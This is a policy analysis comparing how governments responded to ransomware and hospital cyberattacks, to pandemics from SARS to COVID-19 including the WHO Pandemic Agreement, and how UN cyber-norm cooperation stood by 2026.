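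In early July another gang, REvil, attacked through Kaseya, an American company whose software manages other firms' computers. The ransomware infected up to 1,500 businesses, and a Swedish supermarket chain had to close hundreds of shops. Biden telephoned Putin and asked him to act. A few days later REvil's websites went offline, and neither government explained why. The gang came back in September, and in October a police and intelligence operation by several countries forced it offline.

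On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided REvil at the request of the United States and detained 14 people. American officials said that one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial. It was the two countries' most concrete act of cooperation on cybercrime in years. The announcement came while Russian troops were gathering on Ukraine's border and as hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites. Russia may have wanted to show the United States that it would lose such cooperation in a confrontation over Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February, and in April a senior Russian security official said that the United States had closed the channel.

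The prosecutions continued without American involvement, on charges that mainly concerned stolen payment cards. Russian courts convicted eight of the men in 2024 and 2025 and released four of them for time already served. The episode showed that the Russian authorities could find and arrest ransomware criminals when they chose to. The arrangement had no signed text or office to keep it going once the two governments fell out.

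### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

In October 2021, while it was also talking to Moscow, the White House held an online meeting of just over 30 countries, to which it did not invite Russia. The participants agreed to work on network security, the virtual currencies that gangs use, police cooperation and diplomacy, according to Defense Daily's *Countries Agree To Continue Cooperating To Combat Ransomware*. This became the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, credited American leadership with bringing the founders together and said that no multilateral body had dealt specifically with ransomware before (Teo, 2025, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative*).

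A week before the Colonial attack, a task force convened by the Institute for Security and Technology had already published a plan for fighting ransomware, which included a coordinated international campaign. The attack gave the plan a much larger audience, as Chernobyl had done for the 1985 guidelines.

The CRI is voluntary and has no treaty. The White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2022 Joint Statement* (2022) lists 36 countries and the EU as members. By 2024 it had 68 members, including Interpol and regional organisations. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are not on the list in the *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2024 Joint Statement* (2024), reproduced by the American Presidency Project. Australia, Britain, Germany, Singapore and the United States now share the chair.

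Members of the initiative exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses that gangs use, on platforms that Lithuania, Israel and the United Arab Emirates set up, according to the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2023 Joint Statement* (2023). Australia runs a website where a member can ask the others for help. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), members promised to assist any member whose government or essential services are attacked, and the US Treasury promised to share data on the digital wallets that gangs use. In 2024 the chairs of the initiative's task force also invited members to join a statement on denying criminals a safe haven, according to the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2024 Joint Statement* (2024).

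The best-known promise concerns ransoms. In 2023 all 50 members at the time endorsed a statement that "relevant institutions under our national government authority" should not pay them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The members reasoned that ransoms finance the next attack. The promise leaves out private companies, so it would not have stopped Colonial from paying, and it may not cover hospitals run by companies or local governments. It is also unclear whether many national governments had been paying ransoms before they promised to stop.

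Britain, a CRI member, is now going further on its own. It will ban ransomware payments by the public sector and critical infrastructure operators and require medium-sized and large businesses to report attacks, according to *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). A legal ban is a much stronger measure than the CRI statement, but it is national hardening, which Britain could drop without consulting the other members.

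Evidence of the initiative's effect is limited. Officials said before the 2024 summit that the number of attacks was still rising, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that total ransom payments fell by about a third that year, but this followed large police operations against two of the biggest gangs, and some of the countries involved would probably have worked together anyway. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) recorded another twenty developments in government action against ransomware between July and September 2026, so countries are still acting, though not necessarily because of the CRI.

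The Counter Ransomware Initiative may be losing momentum. In October 2025 governments and companies rehearsed their response to a major attack alongside the initiative's summit in Singapore, the first held outside the United States. Both described serious gaps between the cooperation they wanted and what they had, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise*. *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026) counts 76 members but reports that the October 2026 summit, also in Singapore, was the first to end without a joint statement.

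### Hospitals and vaccine research

On 13 March 2020, a day after the Czech government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, ransomware struck the university hospital in Brno, the second-largest hospital in the country. The hospital shut down its network, postponed operations and sent some urgent patients elsewhere. It also housed a major COVID-19 testing laboratory, so the attack drew international attention. No government has publicly said who was responsible. In September ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf. The attackers had apparently meant to target the university, since the ransom note was addressed to it. A patient died after her ambulance had to go to another city, but prosecutors concluded they could not prove the delay had killed her.

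Spies rather than extortionists targeted vaccine research. On 16 July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused the group APT29 of trying to steal it and said the group was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence. Russia denied this. The United States later blamed the same group, a unit of the SVR, for the SolarWinds attack. The group was already using the Orion back door when the three governments accused it. The accusation may have helped laboratories protect themselves, but it did not interrupt the SVR's larger operation.

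Lawyers tried to show that the law already covered such attacks. In May 2020 a group convened at Oxford published a statement that more than a hundred specialists in international law eventually signed. It said that states may not conduct cyber operations that seriously harm essential medical services in other countries, and must do what they feasibly can to stop such operations when they know, or should know, that they are coming from their territory. A second statement in August, on vaccines, covered operations that damage research data or impose large costs on a laboratory, so it is less clear whether it applies to quietly copying data.

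The Oxford statements did not bind any government, but they were useful because they started from the consequences for patients, whereas the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure refers to intentional damage. They also addressed criminal gangs, the most likely culprits, through the duties of the states where the gangs live.

### Two reports in one spring

The UN's Open-Ended Working Group adopted its report on 12 March 2021, and the smaller Group of Governmental Experts adopted its own on 28 May. Both reports reaffirmed the eleven norms and added guidance on how to apply them. The experts had failed to agree on a report in 2017, and relations between the main powers had hardly improved since. The United States had said in January 2021 that Russia was probably behind SolarWinds, and it imposed sanctions on Russia between the two agreements.

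This was largely because the negotiators stopped trying to settle the dispute that had broken the 2017 group, over how a state may respond to an attack. The open group left humanitarian law out of its report and put contested ideas into a separate summary by the chair, which needed nobody's approval. The experts mentioned humanitarian law but noted that it applies only in armed conflict, asked for further study, and added that recalling its principles did not legitimise conflict. The last point answered Cuba's 2017 complaint, although Cuba had no seat in the new expert group.

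The rivalry between the groups probably helped too. Russia and the United States had each sponsored one, so each had reason to want its own to succeed and could not easily undermine the other's without inviting the same in return. In the open group, a government that blocked the text would have had to do so in front of every other UN member. Iran distanced itself from parts of the report but let it pass. The General Assembly had also approved a new open group in December 2020, before either report was finished, so governments could postpone their disagreements. In the autumn of 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, which would have seemed very unlikely three years earlier.

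### Whether the attacks changed the text

The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure let each government decide which infrastructure was critical. The 2021 reports also leave that decision to governments, but both single out health care. The open group wrote that COVID-19 had made it more important to use the existing norms to protect medical services and facilities, and the experts made much the same point.

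The record of the talks supports a causal link. In 2020 the Czech Republic, with Australia, the United States and several other countries, proposed that the open group name medical services as critical infrastructure. The Czech role suggests that the attack on the hospital in Brno was one reason for the proposal. But the reports refer to the pandemic rather than to any particular attack, and the pandemic alone might have been enough to get hospitals mentioned.

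The change is also small. A government could already have treated hospitals as critical infrastructure under the 2015 text, and most people would have assumed it covered them. Since the reports, a state that attacks another's hospitals can no longer say it was unsure of their status. The reports did not cover careless attacks and contained no new requests for states to act against gangs.

There is no evidence that attacks on hospitals fell afterwards. On 14 May 2021, between the two reports, the Conti gang locked the computers of Ireland's health service, which had to cancel appointments across the country. The Irish government refused to pay, and the gang handed over a decryption key for free, but recovery took months. US intelligence officials counted nearly twice as many ransomware attacks on health care worldwide in 2023 as in 2022. Such counts rely heavily on the victims that gangs choose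 to name, so the true trend is uncertain. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, disrupted hospitals and pharmacies across the United States. Another attack that year stopped blood tests in London, and a hospital trust later said that the delay had contributed to a patient's death.

Most of these attackers were criminals, to whom UN norms apply only indirectly, through the states that shelter them. After April 2022 Washington had no working channel for pressing Russia on this. In 2024, however, US prosecutors charged a man whom they linked to North Korean military intelligence with ransomware attacks on American hospitals. If the charge is correct, a UN member breached the norm directly.

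### How each response fares

| | Did the incident cause it? | Does it include the states able to repeat the harm? | Does it commit them to anything new? | Was it in use after five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US response to SolarWinds | Yes, mostly | No | No promise to any other state | Partly; the uniform software rules ended in January 2026 |
| US-Russian contact on ransomware | The topic yes, the summit no | Yes, Russia | Arrests, but no written promise | No; it ended within a year |
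| Counter Ransomware Initiative | Probably, with a plan already in print | No | Modestly, on ransoms and mutual help | Yes, with signs of decline |
| Health care in the 2021 UN reports | The pandemic did; the attacks may have helped | Yes, all UN members | Very little | Yes, as a text |

The Counter Ransomware Initiative's place in this table depends on whether the harm is seen as the gangs' freedom to operate or their income. Russia matters most to the gangs' freedom to operate, and it is not a member. The membership looks much better suited to reducing their income, because many of the organisations that pay ransoms are in member states. Members could do a great deal to cut off that money without Russia's help, but they would have to make joint commitments about ransom payments by private companies, which they have so far avoided.

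The UN text, by contrast, has lasted and covers nearly every country, but keeping it alive has required almost nothing of governments, and hospitals have gained little from it. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that the norms were still under discussion when the successor talks held their first full session in July 2026. Of the four arrangements, only the contact between Washington and Moscow put suspected attackers in custody, and it was the first to end.

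## From SARS to the Pandemic Agreement, 2003 to 2026

Governments negotiating over cyberattacks had only voluntary norms to build on, while health ministries already had binding rules and a United Nations agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), to run them. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) traces the origins of these rules to the nineteenth century. SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 each exposed weaknesses in this arrangement. Governments rewrote the rules after SARS and reorganised WHO after Ebola. After COVID-19 they amended the rules again and adopted a treaty, which no country has yet been able to sign.

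### SARS and the rules of 2005

In the early 1990s the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often hid outbreaks of even these, because other countries tended to respond by shutting out their goods and travellers. Peru lost a great deal of trade this way over cholera in 1991, as did India over plague in 1994. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, asked for a revision of the regulations, but by 2003 the members had still not agreed on one.

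SARS, a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China had no duty to report it and told the WHO only in February 2003. That month an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,100 people fell ill and 774 died. The WHO advised travellers to avoid some of the affected places, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China's delay, although the International Health Regulations did not clearly allow either step. The Option Space credits an unprecedented international effort with containing the virus within four months.

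The Assembly adopted new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. Their main ideas predated SARS, since WHO staff had been working since the 1990s on a duty to report any dangerous disease. But SARS ended the delay, because it showed governments how much an unreported outbreak could harm them.

The Option Space correctly notes that this revision stayed within an existing framework and was not a new binding treaty, but this understates the result. WHO regulations are legally binding and take effect automatically for every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that ratify it. The Regulations now have 196 parties.

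### How the alarm is supposed to work

Under the 2005 Regulations, officials who learn of a worrying outbreak have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A government would therefore have to report a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause before anyone had identified the virus. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

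The WHO may act on reports from journalists, laboratories or other states without waiting for a government to come forward. It may ask the country concerned to confirm the reports, and the country should give a first reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses its help, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows, but it cannot send investigators without the country's consent.

The director-general can then declare a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside specialists normally advises on the decision. The director-general also issues recommendations, which governments may ignore, though a country that restricts travel or trade more severely than recommended is supposed to give the WHO its reasons. The Regulations contain no penalties for reporting late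 or for closing a border without good reason. A government that reports promptly therefore takes an immediate economic risk, with no guarantee that others will help.

### Ebola in 2014

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. By June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control. WHO director-general Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died in West Africa. Internal emails that later reached the press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

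The failure came after Guinea had reported the outbreak. The WHO was slow to use the power it had gained in 2005, and many governments then ignored its advice. Australia and Canada, for example, stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries, against the WHO's recommendation to keep borders open. The epidemic killed about 11,300 people.

Experts called for better international coordination, but no new binding agreement followed. The main lasting result was the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, which in 2016 gave the agency its own operational arm for outbreaks. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) describes the programme's tenth anniversary, at which its former head, Mike Ryan, said that global health systems have often changed only in reaction to crises such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19.

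### January 2020

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and received details on 3 January. So the provision in the 2005 rules for using unofficial sources worked, but the duty to notify worked poorly at best.

Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January. The genome became public on 11 January, when a Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen published it online through an Australian colleague, without official permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

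The WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January and split. The Regulations offered only two options, an emergency or no emergency, and some members wanted something in between. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January, when there were still fewer than a hundred confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel that reported to the WHO's members in 2021 thought that the declaration could have come on 22 January. But it also criticized governments' response to the declaration, and described February 2020 as a lost month. Most governments had waited to see whether the emergency would reach them, so an earlier declaration might have achieved little.

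### What countries shared and what they kept

Scientists cooperated better than governments. Within two days of the genome's publication, the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine without needing a sample of the virus. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020. By 2022 laboratories around the world had put more than ten million virus sequences into GISAID, the main shared database.

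Countries could also suffer for sharing information. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant and promptly warned the world. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The episode did a lot to convince African governments that they got little in return for the information they shared.

Cooperation failed worst over medical supplies. By April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories restricting exports, mostly of masks, protective clothing and similar goods. France and Germany restricted exports of masks even to their EU partners. When vaccines arrived, the EU required permission to export them, and in March 2021 Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. Very little of this was illegal, because trade law allows temporary export limits during shortages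 and the International Health Regulations did not cover them.

The main attempt to share vaccines was COVAX, which the WHO ran with UNICEF and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI. Rich countries could buy doses through it, donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries, and pooling the orders was supposed to give every country fair access. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich governments also signed contracts directly with manufacturers. By one count, high-income countries, with about a seventh of the world's population, had reserved half of all pre-ordered doses by November 2020, before COVAX had the money to compete.

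COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own second wave. COVAX had delivered less than half its target by the deadline and reached its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. It closed at the end of 2023 after delivering nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. That was close to the original target but two years late, and many doses arrived after the deadliest waves. The Option Space blames poor coordination, supply failures and vaccine nationalism, and concludes that governments understood the problem but had stronger reasons to serve their own voters first.

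### Two legal texts

In March 2021 Tedros and about two dozen national leaders called for a pandemic treaty. The WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one, as Omicron was spreading. At the same time they negotiated amendments to the existing Regulations. Those talks nearly collapsed over money, fairness and compliance, but the Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting.

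The amendments added a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to, overwhelms health systems and causes serious social and economic disruption. They also created a committee of states to oversee how countries carry out the Regulations, and a mechanism to help poorer countries fund that work. They did not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations. Munoz Tellez (2025), writing for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls their adoption a significant diplomatic accomplishment at a time of growing nationalism and deliberate misinformation about WHO overreach.

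The Agreement took longer. IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN talks, counts 13 formal rounds before negotiators finished the text on 16 April 2025. Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a committee vote on 19 May. The Financial Express reports 124 votes in favour, none against, and 11 abstentions, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day.

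| | Regulations of 2005 | Amendments of 2024 | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a state becomes bound | Automatically, unless it objects in time | Automatically, unless it objects in time | By signing and ratifying |
| Main new element | Duty to report any event that could become an international emergency | A higher level of alarm and an oversight committee | A share of vaccines, medicines and tests for the WHO to distribute |
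| Position in December 2026 | In force since June 2007 | In force since 19 September 2025 | Not yet open for signature |
| United States | Accepted, with a reservation | Rejected in July 2025 | Left the talks in January 2025 |

### The unfinished annex

The Agreement's most important provision is unfinished. Countries are supposed to share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, during a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would set aside about a fifth of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests for the WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

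Governments had faced this bargain before. Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because, it said, foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled the dispute only in 2011, with a scheme under which flu vaccine makers sign contracts with the WHO and promise part of their output. The new annex would set up a similar scheme for other diseases, though companies now need the samples less than they did then. Moderna, for example, had worked from a published sequence that anyone could download without signing anything.

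Most developing countries therefore want companies to accept obligations before they get the data. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), African countries have proposed a "federated" model. Samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them, and a manufacturer would need both an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Algeria, speaking for the African group, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan argued that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

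Third World Network (2026), an advocacy group for developing countries, says that rich countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the moment of access was one of the main reasons the talks failed to finish on time. In *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026), the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, instead blames polarisation over access to pathogens, which he warns could derail the Agreement. Both complaints reflect a real difficulty, because requiring a contract before each download would give poorer countries leverage but might slow the open sharing that made the vaccines of 2020 so quick to design.

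Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that after a September session they had still not agreed on which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, or whom an advisory group should report to. Delegates found the atmosphere calm, and some saw no reason to hurry. The session that ended on 13 November produced no annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

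The Agreement therefore has no signatures or ratifications as of December 2026. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May, the Agreement could take years to enter into force. The WHO's earlier treaty, on tobacco control, needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months after adoption to enter into force. At that pace, the Agreement would take effect in early 2029.

### The American departure

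President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO in 2020, accusing the agency of serving China, but President Biden reversed the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump ordered it again on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect a year later. The order also ended American participation in the pandemic talks. In July 2025 the United States formally rejected the amended Regulations, according to a Reuters story summarised in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). American officials said the amendments threatened national sovereignty. The Regulations do not say clearly whether a country that leaves the WHO is still bound by the 2005 version.

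The first effect was a loss of funding, since the United States had been the WHO's largest government donor. The agency cut its planned 2026–27 spending from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, even though the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20 percent. It also cut its staff sharply.

The effect on the negotiations was mixed. With the United States absent, no country voted against the Agreement in Geneva. At the UN in New York, where it still has a seat, the United States objected to a non-binding declaration on pandemics, partly because the text referred to the unfinished annex. Fletcher (2026) reports in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that these objections, with those of a few other states, prevented adoption by consensus in September. The General Assembly passed the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina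 and Israel joining the United States against it, according to allAfrica (2026).

The US absence thus made the Agreement easier to adopt but probably less useful. The United States has some of the largest vaccine companies and provides much of the public money for vaccine research. Its companies could still sign their own contracts with the WHO, but the US government would have no duty to let the doses leave the country.

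### The rules under a new outbreak

The amended Regulations had their first serious test eight months after they took effect. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO (2026) describes this as the first time a director-general had done so before convening the advisory committee. The 2005 rules already allowed this when the affected country agreed, so the main change was the agency's willingness to act. Tedros also had to decide whether the outbreak was a pandemic emergency and concluded that it was not.

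The Bundibugyo outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo by 17 November, when the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria. A faster alarm did not stop the epidemic, and WHO names insecurity in the affected areas as the greatest obstacle.

The epidemic did not speed up the annex either. When the Assembly met in May, Tedros cited the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks as reminders of why the annex mattered, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). Delegates had already agreed on 1 May to ask for more time, so the news came too late to change that decision. But after three more negotiating sessions and several thousand deaths, they still disagreed over contracts. African governments, whose people were dying, were among those holding out most firmly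 for binding terms.

### Why only part of it worked

COVID-19 harmed every country, and more severely than any other incident since 1986, but the size of the shock did not decide the outcome. The usual explanations for why it did not produce the strongest agreement are its disputed origin, its unequal harm, a weak agency and fading attention.

The Option Space emphasizes the dispute over the pandemic's origin. Chernobyl's fallout came from one known reactor, but scientists still disagree over whether the coronavirus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that it could not settle the question because China had not provided the data it needed. The dispute damaged relations between Washington and Beijing and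 helps explain the American exit. It explains much less about the annex, because the argument there is over who gets vaccines and China supports the Agreement.

The WHO cannot compel a government to report, and it relies on donors for most of its money. The IAEA also had no power to investigate an unreported accident, yet states gave it a useful treaty within five months of Chernobyl. An agency without such powers can manage a narrow agreement but struggles when its members want different things.

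Attention faded. The text of the Pandemic Agreement took more than three years, and by then most governments had moved on. One of the agreement's architects warned of lost momentum in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Yet the amendments passed in 2024, when attention was already low.

The amendments and the Agreement offer the most informative comparison available because they came out of the same pandemic, the same agency and largely the same governments. The disputed origin and the weak agency therefore cannot explain why only the amendments are in force. The two differ in how they bind states and in how much they demand. The amendments call for oversight and better preparation, and they bind any state that does not reject them. The annex would have a few countries and their companies promise scarce goods to everyone else in advance,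 and each parliament must then approve it. Unequal harm matters because it determined what each side wanted from the treaty. Rich countries had got their vaccines and mainly wanted faster access to pathogens, while poorer countries remembered having to wait for theirs.

### A foundation or an empty text

When the Agreement was adopted, Tedros called it "a victory for public health, science and multilateral action" (UN Geneva, 2025). Supporters can point to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone, which began with modest limits on harmful chemicals and became much stricter as governments continued to meet. The Agreement would also set up regular meetings of its members. A fifth of production would be far more than poorer countries could count on in 2021. Tedros has urged negotiators to accept a system that works now and improve it later.

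Critics reply that there is little to improve yet. The Option Space notes that the Agreement has no direct enforcement authority and does not include the United States. The Agreement's drafters stated that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, and they left technology transfers to "mutually agreed" terms. The EU, which backs the Agreement, still insists that such transfers be voluntary.

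Both sides' arguments depend partly on an annex that does not exist yet. Without it, the critics are right, because the remaining duties are mostly general promises to prepare and cooperate. If the annex includes binding contracts, the Agreement would do something new, since the contracts would apply directly to companies and could work even if governments enforced nothing. The Montreal comparison is also weaker than it looks. Substitutes for the banned chemicals were becoming profitable when governments signed that treaty, whereas sending vaccines abroad in a pandemic leaves fewer for voters at home.

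### How the health agreements score

The 2005 International Health Regulations are the strongest example of lasting cooperation. The revision that produced them began before SARS, but the outbreak is the most likely reason it was completed. The revised rules introduced a duty to report any dangerous event. Nearly every state is a party, which matters because an outbreak can begin anywhere. Governments and the WHO have used the rules repeatedly since 2007, though China's conduct in 2020 and the border closures of 2014 and 2021 show that states can disregard them with little consequence.

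COVAX clearly came from the pandemic and was new in scale, but it fails on commitment because rich countries joined without giving up the right to buy ahead of everyone else, and on durability because it closed within four years. The bodies that ran it survive, so a successor would not have to start from nothing.

COVID-19 also caused the 2024 amendments, which modestly expand states' commitments. They bind nearly as many states as the 2005 text, but the United States, the largest donor to global health, rejected them, and Italy did not support them. They will have been in force for five years in September 2030.

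The Pandemic Agreement passes only the test of cause, though its central bargain is older than COVID-19. It has no members, so nobody knows whether the countries with the biggest vaccine factories will join, and its most demanding promise is still in draft. The test of durability cannot begin until the Agreement is in force.

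## What remained of cyber cooperation by 2026

By December 2026, governments had negotiated three UN arrangements on cyber security that did not exist when COVID-19 began: a permanent forum, a directory of officials to contact about an incident, and a cybercrime treaty that is not yet in force. All three came out of years of talks, and no single attack prompted any of them. During those talks, several of the same governments were breaking into foreign power, water and telephone networks.

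### The last working group

When the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) reported in March 2021, a second group with a mandate until 2025 had already been set up to succeed it. The second group could adopt texts only by consensus. Russia invaded Ukraine between its first and second sessions, yet the group agreed on a progress report in July 2022, two more in 2023 and 2024, and a final report on 11 July 2025. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the results as evidence that collective action remained possible even in the worst security climate.

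The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) recommends little new action. Of its eighteen recommendations, fourteen are for states to continue something they were already doing, and nine of those are about continuing discussions. The other four are to hold regular simulation exercises, organise round tables on helping states with weak defences, build a web portal and set up a new forum.

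The list of threats grew as governments recorded their concern about undersea cables, the market for hacking tools, and AI models that make attacks easier. They repeated the 2021 compromise wording on humanitarian law, an issue that had helped break up the 2017 expert group. Proposals for new norms remained under discussion.

Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on human rights online, thought governments had conceded too much to reach agreement. Its *Consensus at what cost?* (2025) calls the new forum a major achievement but criticises the report for not reflecting what states had discussed over the previous years. Some of what remained in the report was vague. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* notes that a proposed fund for poorer countries stayed in the text without specifics, while the United States questioned its use.

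### A forum without an end date

Diplomats call the new forum the Global Mechanism for short. It covers threats, norms, international law, measures to build confidence between states, and help for states with weak defences. It may also consider new norms and binding obligations. It has no power to investigate an attack or decide who was responsible.

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. It holds a plenary session and a week of smaller meetings in each of the first four years, then a conference to review how it operates. One of its two thematic groups deals with specific security problems and the other with training and aid.

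In 2024 governments endorsed "the principle of consensus" for decisions of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security, in a text published by the UN General Assembly. Under consensus a text passes if nobody objects, so a government that dislikes it can stay quiet and let it pass, as Iran did in 2021. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that treating consensus as unanimity would slow the work and weaken its results. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, published by the EU-funded cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, argues that the rule already gives every state a veto in practice.

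The first meetings support the pessimists, at least on procedure. At the organisational session in March 2026, Iran and Russia wanted to change the agenda, and delegates left without agreeing on it or choosing people to run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. In July they agreed on agendas for 2026 and 2027 but argued again over the appointments. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) from NAMIB, a Russian information security association. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the EU wanted governments to carry out the measures they had already accepted. The two sides had disagreed in much the same way for two decades.

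Governments also disagreed about letting outside organisations take part. Companies and researchers run or study most of the networks under discussion, and 92 organisations applied. Governments blocked 50 of them. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

A permanent forum still has some advantages. *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, a paper from the European think tank interface, welcomes a single lasting framework after decades of temporary ones. Having one forum also spares governments a repeat of December 2018, when the General Assembly created two rival groups. But EU Cyber Direct observes that the old groups produced their reports partly because their mandates were about to expire. Without a deadline, delegates can put off agreement for another year. The thematic groups hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the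 UN's disarmament office, so it is too early to know whether the Mechanism can solve a practical problem.

### Whom to call

The directory of contact points is the working group's most practical result. Governments settled its design in 2023 and launched it on 9 May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. More than 115 states had joined by July 2025, according to the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. Roughly two-fifths of UN members had not.

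Under the procedure the UN General Assembly published in 2023, an official whose ministry finds an attack coming from a server abroad calls or emails the contact in the other country. The official gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident, asks for information, and says how urgent the matter is and which agency will handle it. The other side answers immediately if it can. Otherwise it promises to look into it and, where appropriate, estimates how long that will take.

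Using the directory is voluntary at every step. The 1986 nuclear convention obliges the state where an accident happens to warn others without being asked. A victim using the directory has to notice the attack, work out where it seems to come from, and ask a government that need not reply. If that government ordered the attack, its answer will probably be worthless. The directory is more useful when criminals have rented a server in a country whose officials know nothing about it.

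The UN sends participants in its directory a test message, known as a "ping", twice a year to check that somebody responds. Governments also held a four-day rehearsal in March 2025. The final report mentions these tests but no real incident, and no government appears to have announced using the directory in a real incident since. After the July 2026 session, EU Cyber Direct still listed turning the directory into a working crisis tool among the remaining tasks.

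The lack of published messages doesn't prove that the UN directory failed, since governments rarely publish them. Many states also have other channels, because national emergency response teams often know one another and some regional organisations keep their own directories. An official in a hurry may well call a familiar colleague instead. The directory probably matters most to countries outside those networks.

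### The cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began with a Russian campaign. Russia had refused to join the Budapest Convention of 2001, partly because it lets investigators in one country obtain some data stored in another without asking that country's government. Russia had sought a global replacement since at least 2010, so the idea did not come from WannaCry or NotPetya. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and EU members opposed. Five years later the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote.

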